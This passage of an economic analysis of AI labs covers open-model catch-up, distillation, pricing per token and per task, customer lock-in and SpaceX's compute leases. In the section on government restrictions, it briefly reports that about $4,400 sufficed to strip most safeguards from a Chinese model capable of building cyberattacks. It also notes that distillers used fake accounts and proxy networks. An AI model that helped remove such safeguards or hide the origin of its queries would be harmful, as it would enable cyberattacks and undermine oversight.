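| Average of 18 benchmarks, to June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

It isn't clear that the gap is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Cloutier and colleagues do see a clear trend across what they define as three eras of language models, with open models taking half as long in each era as in the one before to match the first leading closed model. But that is only three data points, and each era uses different benchmarks. They also describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a breakthrough and the others then work out how it was done.

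A lead of a few months can matter a lot for some work and very little for the rest. Mozilla estimates that when the leading closed model could handle tasks of up to about 12 hours, open models could handle tasks of up to about 8. The closed lab had an advantage only on tasks between those lengths, because customers could use either model for shorter tasks and neither was reliable for longer ones. That range moves upwards as both kinds of model improve, so a lab has to keep finding customers for the longest and hardest work.

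The gap also varies by type of work. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed model in a test of agents using a computer's command line. In professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63 per cent of comparisons.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only those answers, even though the stronger model's maker may have paid experts and run thousands of experiments to teach it to solve the problems. Kirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that this lets a rival get close to the frontier for a fraction of the cost and then undercut the original on price.

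Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a model that earns $500 million a month after computing costs, until a rival catches up and the margin disappears. With a 12-month lead, the model earns $6 billion and the lab makes a $3 billion profit. If distillation cuts the lead to four months, the same model earns $2 billion and the lab loses $1 billion.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Federal investigators found that Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks that hide where requests come from.

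The gap is probably small for reasons besides distillation. DeepSeek's efficient design came partly from its own engineering. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, suggests that performance may rise only slowly with computing power, so that the American labs' much larger budgets buy only a small lead. Amodei also thinks training has diminishing returns.

Copying has limits too. A model that learns mostly from another's answers will tend to stay behind it, and the copier can't start until the stronger model is available. Labs can also release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so a lab can often renew its lead before rivals close it. Kirk expects Anthropic to keep its best model for internal use. That would make the model much harder to copy, but Anthropic would earn nothing from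 selling it.

### Price per token and price per task

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, a million output tokens (about 750,000 words) cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By the price-ceiling rule, a customer should choose Fable over Kimi K3 only if a million Fable tokens are worth at least $35 more to them than a million Kimi K3 tokens.

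Prices for a fixed level of quality have fallen fast. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, an average fall of two thirds a year.

But customers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need to finish it. Kirk gives the formula:

*cost per task = cost per token × tokens per task*

Suppose a closed model charges $50 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens to finish a task, while an open model charges $15 per million and uses 500,000. The task costs $10 with the closed model and $7.50 with the open one, so the open model is 70 per cent cheaper per token but only 25 per cent cheaper per task.

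The cost of fixing mistakes can make the closed model cheaper overall. If the closed model fails 10 per cent of the time, the open one fails 30 per cent of the time, and each failure takes $60 of an employee's time to fix, the average cost per task is $16 with the closed model and $25.50 with the open one. These numbers are invented, and good public data on the cost of finished tasks are scarce, but the example illustrates why a company might reasonably pay several times as much per token for the closed model.

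Falling prices can also lead customers to spend more. Suppose a company uses AI for 1,000 jobs a month, each needing a million tokens at $10 per million, so it spends $10,000. The price then falls by 80 per cent, to $2. The company now finds AI worth using for 4,000 jobs a month and lets the AI check its own work, which triples the tokens per job. It uses 12 billion tokens and spends $24,000.

The lab's profit depends on its costs. If computing originally cost the lab $4 per million tokens, it made $6,000 in the first month. If that cost falls to $1, the lab makes $12,000 after the price cut. If the cost falls only to $1.90, the lab makes $1,200, even though its revenue has more than doubled. Rising spending on AI is therefore weak evidence that the labs will profit from it.

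Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose sharply in the first half of 2026 and was still well above $1 in the third quarter, while many capable open models were available. If prices had fallen to the cost of running the models, Anthropic's revenue couldn't have been higher than its computing bill, which also includes research. But demand was growing faster than the supply of computing during that period, so prices could be very different once computing is plentiful.

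### American companies that use Chinese models

In a November 2026 report on American companies that use Chinese AI, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees found that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, run on servers in the United States, to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them would take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only when an outside developer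 noticed.

Coinbase's chief executive says the company halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, according to Fortune. DoorDash's technology chief says it gives Kimi "lower-level work". This suggests that companies may send routine jobs to open models and pay for closed ones when a job is hard.

Open models lead by volume on some measures. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the main open-model repository over the previous year. Mozilla finds that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, were open-weight. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and its users are probably unusually willing to switch models.

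Open models can supply most of the tokens and still earn little of the revenue. If they supply 80 per cent of all tokens at $1 per million and closed models supply the rest at $25, the closed labs collect 86 per cent of the revenue. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* notes that Anthropic and Google still earn more per token than the Chinese developers, and Menlo Ventures estimates that the frontier labs receive most of what businesses spend on generative AI.

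Open models also take money and effort to run. In Mozilla's survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Developers complained most often about computing costs, security, maintenance and setup. Cloutier and colleagues rate Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks but still prefer Fable for daily work. This is partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because model developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks.

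Friedman, in *Closed Source vs Open Source AI*, calls the part of a capability gap that buyers will pay for the "monetizable spread", and thinks it is shrinking faster than the gap itself. *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* is more optimistic about the labs, arguing that smarter models open up large new markets. Both could be right, since customers may stop paying extra for help with emails while they start paying for agents that can run a research project. The labs' profits would then depend on new uses appearing as fast as open models take over the old ones.

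### Who pays for open models, and who might restrict them

Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use, which leaves those developers with no obvious way to pay for the next model. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares giving models away with the strategy of American internet companies, which gave away email and social networks and made money from users' attention. However, a developer gets no money or user attention from a model that runs on someone else's servers.

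The House chairmen found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help to cover. Some developers have started to charge more. New licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and in August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. At the top of that range, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $4 per million output tokens, still less than a tenth of Fable's price.

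Open models don't need to be profitable themselves if someone else benefits from them. China's government wants influence abroad, and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models give Chinese chip makers something to design their chips around. Amazon can earn money from Ergo by renting out the machines it runs on. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a group of middle-sized powers pay for a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, purely to keep the labs competing.

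Governments could also make open models harder to get. Cheung and Wang report that the Chinese government is moving towards a system in which developers can release basic models freely, frontier models need a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside China. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban over the summer and decided against it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

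The chairmen's security concerns may become more persuasive as models improve. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite evidence that it cost about $4,400 to strip most of the safeguards from a Chinese model that can build complete cyberattacks. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

Restrictions might not help the closed labs much. Companies can keep using models they have already downloaded, although these will become outdated. The chairmen also want an American programme to develop open-weight models. If it succeeded, the labs would face the same low prices from a domestic competitor. Kirk points out that rules on dangerous capabilities can also slow the release of closed models, which gives followers more time to catch up.

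### If the labs don't keep the profits

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect profits to go to the layers above and below the labs. The layer below includes suppliers such as TSMC and Nvidia, which have few real competitors. AI chips are projected to take 60 per cent of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. A lab that needs more computing power has to compete for it, while its customers can switch to another model at will.

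Companies that put AI to work form the layer above the labs. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants to detect fraud. Existing models can do much of the analysis, but officials still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. A better model would help only a little, so most of the reward would go to organisations that can redesign their work around AI.

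Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence. If several labs develop it at about the same time, they will compete on price, while drug companies will profit from better drugs and engineering firms from better materials. But those companies also compete with each other, so if every drug company has the same AI, much of the gain will go to patients and insurers, except where a company has a patent or data that others lack.

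*The End of the Foundation Model Era* makes the strongest version of the prediction, that labs will become something like utilities. It argues that anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes and that customers can replace a lab's service in an afternoon, so the labs lack the switching costs that protect cloud companies. The labs would still have huge fixed costs while competition pushed prices towards the cost of serving one more request.

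Parts of this prediction look wrong so far. The paper, published in March 2026, argued that private investors had inflated the labs' valuations and that public investors would judge the labs on their real finances. But investors in Anthropic's November listing valued it at $1.3 to $1.5 trillion, more than three times the $380 billion valuation from February that the paper criticised. Anthropic had also made an operating profit in the second quarter. Public investors can be wrong too, though, and two good quarters don't disprove a prediction about the long run.

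Kirk thinks Anthropic could end up with a profit margin closer to Walmart's 3 per cent than Microsoft's 43 per cent. A value of $1.5 trillion requires $120 billion a year in steady profit, and at a 3 per cent margin Anthropic would need $4 trillion in annual revenue to earn that. A lab selling a commodity could do worse than an electricity company, because the lab has no exclusive territory.

### Which premises the evidence supports

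The evidence mostly supports the premise that labs have similar inputs. Google designs its own chips, but it also supplies them to Anthropic. Rival labs can buy some of the same training data. Bot Mutiny cites a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms sell about $500 million of training data a year to Chinese labs. Computing power is the main exception, because American labs have far more of it.

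The labs' models are close in measured ability. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's best model tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Open models are a few months behind. But customers still notice differences that an index doesn't measure. In the third quarter, for example, some users disliked Anthropic's new models and preferred OpenAI's.

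Nobody has yet tested the premise that self-improving AI will lead every lab to equally good methods. Labs are converging now largely because they copy each other, draw on published research and make similar investments, and this might not continue if they stopped releasing their best models. Self-improvement could also widen the gap between labs, if the lab with the best AI uses it to build the next one sooner.

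The evidence so far suggests that frontier prices have not fallen to cost. Prices for older and easier work have fallen very far, and the labs can charge little more for it than the price of open models. A stronger test will come when computing is no longer scarce. If Anthropic's revenue then fell below its computing bill while customers were still using more AI every month, the argument that prices fall to cost would look much stronger.

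## Labs that sell software and finished work instead of model access

A lab whose model is no better than its rivals' can still try to sell products built around the model that customers can't easily replace. In 2025 and 2026, the leading labs moved from selling model access towards coding tools, workplace agents and industry-specific products. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that edits and tests a company's software, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agents in April and May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

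Claude Code started as an internal tool. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic decided to sell it because its own engineers adopted it so quickly. He said the company had hundreds of programmers who could test a coding product every day, but none of the resources needed to start a drug company.

AI companies released products for other kinds of work in 2026. Anthropic released a legal plug-in for its office agent, Claude Cowork, in February and a fuller product, Claude for Legal, in May. OpenAI released Astra for Law in September. Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal in October, becoming the fourth major AI company in five months to build a legal product (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). Any advantage from being first into an industry may therefore be brief.

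### The case for moving up the stack

In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue that selling model access is unlikely to repay the money going into AI, but selling products might. They expect AI to follow much the same economics as earlier technologies. The "stack" is the industry's layers, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top.

Narayanan and Kapur looked at six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure: railways, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation. Most ended up with thin margins. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. The two exceptions were cloud companies, which made it expensive for customers to leave, and TSMC, which has a near-monopoly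 on the most advanced chips.

Business software has done much better, with gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: another copy costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and a program stays useful long enough for its developer to spread the cost over many years. A lab can try to make leaving hard, but the other two advantages are hard to match because every request uses computing power and models go out of date within months.

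Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns of the railway, electricity and telecommunications companies. If he is right, the history is weaker evidence about labs, whose prices no regulator sets. Narayanan and Kapur therefore also rely on the theory of Bertrand competition, which they think fits model access unusually well. Every lab can serve the whole market, for example, whereas many railways had local monopolies. Narayanan and Kapur expect the present shortage of computing power, which keeps prices up, to end.

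They also calculate how much the industry would have to sell to recover its investment in AI infrastructure, which estimates put at $4 to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. With a net margin of 5 per cent, recovering that over five years would take revenue of $16 to $32 trillion a year. This is probably far too high, because companies normally deduct the cost of their equipment, year by year, before calculating net margin. If all other costs took half of revenue, sales of about $1.8 to $3.6 trillion a year would cover the investment and leave a 5 per cent margin. Even that is at least ten times what businesses now spend on generative AI.

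A lab could escape by becoming a monopoly, which Narayanan and Kapur consider unlikely, or by selling products. The most ambitious product is a "digital worker" that joins a team and does a job. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first from a major lab. A lab that sells finished work competes for a company's wage bill instead of the technology budget that pays for software. Beliūnas (2026) reports in *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow* that the investment firm Sequoia puts the market for services at $10 to $20 trillion, against about $650 billion for software.

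When Microsoft or Google includes AI in its office software, the AI looks free to customers, while a lab that sells only AI has to persuade them to pay for it separately.

### What makes a customer stay

Suppose an insurer uses a lab's agent to handle claims. A rival's agent is just as good, but switching to it would cost the insurer $300,000. If the insurer plans three years ahead, the lab can charge up to $100,000 a year more than the rival and still keep the contract.

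Part of that cost comes from what the agent has stored. After two years, it has a record of past conversations, the insurer's documents and instructions for unusual claims. A rival's model may be equally capable but would start without any of this. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a digital worker whose memory can't be transferred would be like an employee the company could never fire. For now, though, most company records are in established systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which the labs don't control.

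The agent also needs access to the claims database, email and payments, and the insurer has to check and approve each connection again if it changes supplier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is built so deeply into the systems companies use to test and release software that they wouldn't replace it even if a rival had a better model. But many connections aren't exclusive. A law firm could switch from Claude to ChatGPT and keep using Harvey, which makes AI for law firms. Harvey is available inside Claude, according to the newsletter coai, and was among 26 legal technology plug-ins that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in September (Ambrogi, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, 2026).

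A customer may also stay with a lab because employees are used to its agent. They learn how to get good work out of it and may forget how to do the task without it. Some also become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Buyers of legal advice or writing often can't tell which of two answers is better, even afterwards, so reputation matters more than price.

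The most direct way to keep customers is through contracts with minimum spending, prepaid credits or terms of several years. So far, contracts protect little of Anthropic's business. Sacra reports that the company's contracted future revenue had risen to $13.8 billion by the end of September, but that equals only about two and a half months of sales. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts and consider using several models.

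A product could also improve with use, as Google's search engine did, if the lab trained its agent on the insurer's claims. Many companies don't let labs train on their data, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that one willing customer in each industry could be enough to start the process. A rival lab might also find another willing insurer.

Competition to sign up customers reduces what a lab gains from lock-in. If two equally good labs each expect to earn an extra $300,000 from the insurer later, each will offer it discounts of up to $300,000 now. A lab gains most from lock-in if it signs customers before it has a good rival.

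### How use can favour the first supplier

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model how a lab that sells only model access can still keep a customer. The customer is a software firm that adapts the lab's model and sells the result to users.

In the first period, the only lab sets a fee for each unit of use and decides how open to make its model, for example by publishing documentation, tools or the model's weights. The software firm then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and users decide how much to use the product. In the second period, a second lab enters with an equally capable model and a low fee. Both labs announce their terms, and the software firm chooses one model and adapts it.

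While its product is running, the software firm learns where the first model fails, which instructions work and how to test it. This makes the same model cheaper to adapt next time. The first lab's openness has the opposite effect on loyalty, because the firm can reuse public tools and documentation with the second lab's model. In the paper's simplest units:

*cost of staying = effort² ÷ ((1 + k × first-period use) × (1 + openness of the first lab's new offer))*

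*cost of switching = effort² ÷ ((1 + first-period openness) × (1 + openness of the second lab's offer))*

Here k measures how much the firm learns from use. In the second period, both labs charge the same low fee and are as open as possible, so the firm stays if

*k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness*

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the software firm earns 5 per unit of use, the lab's fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5. Suppose k is 0.2, the fee is 2.5 and the lab chooses an openness of 1, which leads to first-period use of 2.5. An effort of 10 in the second period costs the firm 26.7 if it stays and 20 if it switches, so it switches. If the lab had limited openness to 0.33, use would have been only 1.67, but staying and switching would both cost 30. By assumption, the firm stays when the costs are equal.

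The lab's most profitable choice depends on k, as the paper's formulas show for three values:

| Learning (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Second-period supplier | First lab's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Second lab | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | First lab | 7.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | First lab | 9.00 |

When learning is weak, the lab charges a high fee and lets the software firm leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the lab keeps the high fee but restricts openness. When learning is strong, it charges very little at first, so that the software firm uses the model heavily and becomes expensive to win away. A rule requiring full openness would end the lock-in, but in the last row the lab would respond by raising its fee to 2.5, and first-period use would fall to 3.13.

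In the model, a lab can also have a reason to own the application. If k is 0.2, the first lab and the software firm earn a combined 26.9 as separate companies and 50.8 if they merge, because the merged company pays no internal fee and learns more from heavier use. If k is 0.1, merging reduces their combined profit from 43.4 to 41.0, because the merged company gives up the option to use the second lab's model.

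The software firm in this model considers only its current profit. A real firm that saw the lock-in coming could test several AI models from the start. Much of what it learns may carry over to other models. For example, a firm that has worked out how to judge a contract review can give the same test to any model. Xu and colleagues find that such transferable experience makes the customer harder to keep.

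### What the products earn, and what happened to software companies

Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital. The February figure was roughly 13 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first quarter. Anthropic's revenue totals don't separate products from model access. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but that excludes some product revenue, because large companies also pay by use when their staff work with Claude's applications. ChatGPT has long brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Figures for the newer industry products are scarce.

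Investors reacted long before any such figures existed. Anthropic released its legal plug-in on 2 February 2026, and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, had its worst day on the stock market since 1988 (Pajkovic, *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*, 2026). *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that an index of 153 business software companies had fallen by 23.8 per cent by 10 April.

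By October, American software shares were at their highest of the year because investors expected better earnings and worried less about AI (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). The recovery was very uneven. The security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks at least doubled in value during the year (虎嗅网, 2026, *2026软件行业K 型分化*). But ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, was down almost 43 per cent in late November, and Salesforce lost 16 per cent in a single week (AktienCheck, 2026, *Salesforce Aktie*).

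ServiceNow's share price fell because of investors' fears rather than lost customers, since its revenue had grown by 22 per cent in the first quarter. 虎嗅网 expects AI to hurt companies that charge per employee for simple functions, and to help those with industry knowledge, customer data and control over who may do what. A lab would need the same things to lock customers in.

### When a lab competes with its own customers

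Spellbook sells an AI tool that reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word, and it built much of the tool on Claude. In a case study published by Anthropic, a Spellbook engineer says the company used Claude for many of the product's features because it was often well ahead of other models. Anthropic then entered the contract-review market itself with Claude for Legal. Spellbook later moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a November Forbes report cited by Sacra.

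This shows how quickly a customer can leave when it buys only model access. According to the case study, Spellbook has Claude Fable draft a set of criteria, which its lawyers check, and then looks for other models that perform about as well. But Spellbook still depended on a competitor after moving to OpenAI, because OpenAI also sells a legal product.

Anthropic's entry may also have helped Spellbook. Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, said that weekly demonstrations to lawyers rose from about 200 to 450 after the news about Claude's legal tools, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*. Lawyers who read about Claude may well have gone looking for a specialist tool, though not every demonstration leads to a sale.

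A lab that starts selling software has to weigh the new sales against the customers it could lose. Suppose lawyers pay a software firm $100 million a year, and the firm pays a lab $20 million for model access, of which the lab keeps $12 million after computing costs. The lab launches a similar product at the same price and spends $10 million a year on sales and support. If the software firm then moves to a rival lab, the first lab must win about 24 per cent of the lawyers to earn as much as before.

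Labs can also cut off customers' access to their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. As Anthropic enters more industries, that rule could apply to more of its customers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI was interested in buying, with less than five days' notice, according to The State of AI.

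Large customers have reason to protect themselves. This matters to Anthropic because its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Cursor, which called itself Anthropic's largest customer in January 2025, now belongs to SpaceX, an Anthropic rival (Schmalbach, 2026, *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?*).

### Charging by token, by user or by result

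Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. It also sells team subscriptions at $20 to $125 per user per month. A lab could also charge for each completed task.

| Charge | The lab earns more when | Main problem for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Customers use more computing | The price is the same for trivial and valuable work |
| Per user | More employees have access | Agents can replace the employees who hold the subscriptions |
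| Per completed task | The agent succeeds more often | Lab and customer may disagree about what counts as success |

Amodei told Patel that advice to restart a computer might be worth a few cents, while advice to a drug company about changing a molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars, even if both take about the same number of tokens. A lab that charges per token would get about the same amount for each. He expects some labs to charge for results or by the hour, as people do for their work.

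Suppose a company gets 100,000 customer-service requests a month and employs 100 people to answer them, at a cost of $6 per request. An AI agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each request, which costs $1 at Opus 5.5 prices. The agent resolves 70 per cent of requests, and the lab spends 40 cents on computing for every request, resolved or not.

| Charge | Price | Monthly revenue | Left after computing |
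|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | $1 per request | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Per user | $125 per employee | $12,500 | −$27,500 |
| Per completed task | $3 per resolved request | $210,000 | $170,000 |

Charging by result earns the lab almost three times as much as charging for tokens. The customer accepts because the agent saves it $420,000 in staff costs, and it keeps half of that. Charging per user earns the least, and if the customer then cut its staff to 30, the lab's revenue would drop to $3,750.

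Now a rival offers an equally good agent at $1 per request. The customer would pay the rival $100,000 for the same 70,000 resolved requests, or $1.43 each, so the first lab can't charge more than that. Its revenue falls back to $100,000, which eliminates the gain from charging by result. If the rival cuts its price to its computing cost of 40 cents per request, the first lab can charge only 57 cents per resolved request and has nothing left after paying for computing.

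The first lab can still charge more if its agent is better or if switching is expensive. If the rival's agent resolves only 60 per cent of requests at $1 each, the first lab can charge up to $2.29 per resolved request. If the agents are equally good but switching would cost the customer the equivalent of $30,000 a month, it can charge up to $1.86. Charging by result lets a lab profit from these advantages but doesn't create them.

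Charging by result can also win customers who doubt that the agent works. A company that expects the agent to resolve only one request in ten would pay at most 60 cents per attempt, so it would refuse a price of $1. But it would accept $3 per success, because it pays nothing for failures.

Measuring success is hard, though. Narayanan and Kapur note that customers could pack several problems into one request to save on fees, and that suppliers could close requests without solving the problems. The labs would also have to accept low payments where AI achieves little. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

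### Agents could also make it cheap to leave

A capable agent could weaken all these plans for lock-in by doing much of the work that makes switching expensive. It could rewrite the insurer's connections to its claims database, copy its documents, convert its stored instructions for another model, and test the new system on thousands of old claims. If this cut the cost of switching from $300,000 to $30,000, the lab could charge only $10,000 a year more than its rival, down from $100,000.

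Common standards have a similar effect. Anthropic itself created one, the Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to outside tools and data. Narayanan and Kapur accept that if open standards keep the software that coordinates agents simple and easy to replace, the value may go to the companies that use AI and the firms that install it for them.

Agents can't remove every barrier to switching. They can't cancel a contract or copy a memory that the lab refuses to release, and lawyers and regulators may still want people to approve a new system. Legal Geek's *AI game plans* says that switching models isn't a quick decision in highly regulated sectors such as law, but also that established legal platforms are moving towards several suppliers. Thomson Reuters has rebuilt its legal assistant on Anthropic's tools while developing its own model, according to Law Gazette's *US government's clashes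 with AI pioneers over national security*.

Easier switching would help the labs take customers from established software companies, because agents could move a company's records out of Salesforce or SAP. It would also make those customers harder for the labs to keep.

Demand already moves quickly between labs. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time rose from about 50 to 73 per cent in ten weeks in early 2026. Those companies had no earlier supplier to leave, so the rise isn't direct evidence about switching costs. But Sacra finds that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. If that continues, even the labs' coding products have weaker lock-in than PitchBook suggests.

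### Amodei's case for selling model access

Amodei thinks selling access through an API is "more durable than many people think". Any product suits only models within a certain range of abilities, so rapid progress can make it obsolete, and Amodei believes this is starting to happen to the chatbot. Each new model also lets people build things they couldn't build three months earlier. Amodei imagines a thousand people experimenting with a model. A hundred of them start companies, ten of those succeed, and two or three become the main way people use that generation of models. A lab that sells access earns money from all of them without guessing which will win.

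This is a good reason to expect demand for model access to last, but the price could still fall to cost. New uses help a lab's profits most while only the newest models can handle them, and open-weight models have been catching up within months. A lab also has the most reason to compete with its most successful customers. Narayanan and Kapur cite AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that frontier labs will let their API businesses decay to protect products with higher margins.

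OpenAI is trying to sell both software and model access in law. It offers Astra for Law to law firms and also lets API customers such as Harvey and Legora build their own products on it (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). If a law firm chooses Harvey over ChatGPT, OpenAI can still earn money from the underlying model, as long as Harvey doesn't switch to another lab.

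## SpaceX's computing leases and the suppliers' share of the profits

A lab has to pay for computing whether it sells model access or finished work, and data-centre owners can charge more when capacity is scarce. In May and June 2026, SpaceX leased data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google at well above the usual price. It had the capacity because it bought xAI in February, and xAI had built the Colossus data centres in Memphis for its Grok models.

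### The terms of the leases

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus. That comes to about $45 billion over three years. In its November filing, Anthropic valued its SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion, so it has apparently rented much more since the original deal.

The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reports that Google's lease runs from October 2026 to June 2029, which makes it worth about $30 billion. Google described the capacity as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. A third customer, the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection, is paying $150 million a month through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

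*Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's original lease covers about 325,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and Google's about 110,000. That works out to about $3,800 per chip each month for Anthropic and about $8,400 for Google. Together the leases bring in $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

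### What a megawatt costs and earns

Chips differ so much that the industry often compares prices per megawatt of electrical power. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave his estimates in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*.

| Dylan Patel's estimates | Per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Usual cost of computing | $10 to $15 million |
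| SpaceX's price to Anthropic | $25 million |
| SpaceX's price to Google | $40 million |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its highest | $50 million |

At those prices, Anthropic is renting about 600 megawatts under the original lease and Google about 275. Each of Google's chips would then use about a third more power than each of Anthropic's, which suggests Google is getting newer chips.

Anthropic's accounts offer a rough check on these estimates. Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic started 2026 with just under 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) and will end it with more than 5, so it may have averaged about 4 in the third quarter. At that average, its $9.9 billion computing bill for the quarter was about $10 million per megawatt, annualized, and its revenue was $17 million per megawatt. The revenue figure is far below $50 million because, Patel estimates, labs use only about 40 per cent of their computing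 to serve customers, and most of the rest for research. Counting only that 40 per cent, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $43 million per megawatt.

Anthropic can therefore afford SpaceX's prices for only part of its computing. If it paid $25 million per megawatt for all 4 gigawatts, its bill would be $100 billion a year, above its annualised revenue of $68 billion.

### Why SpaceX could charge so much

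Most computing capacity is sold before it is built. A typical cloud company has to borrow to build a data centre, and lenders want to see a signed customer contract first. The customer can bargain hard because the builder can't start without that contract. The builder earns a decent margin, but it fixes its price before the data centre opens.

SpaceX had enough money to build data centres before finding customers for them. Grok lagged behind Claude and ChatGPT, so SpaceX had spare computing capacity when Anthropic's sales were rising sharply. A new data centre can take years to build, and Anthropic could earn far more than $25 million from each extra megawatt it used to serve customers. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, says SpaceX can charge a premium to customers that need computing immediately.

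On an earnings call in August, SpaceX (2026) told investors that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. Dylan Patel estimates that servers and networking cost $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt. At Google's price, the rent would cover that in 12 to 15 months, before electricity and other running costs. At $13 million per megawatt, it would take more than three years. SpaceX's claim implies that it builds unusually cheaply or that its newest leases are priced even higher than Google's. The company also said that the economics had improved with each agreement, and that in July it had signed another $6.7 billion of contracts for the six months from October.

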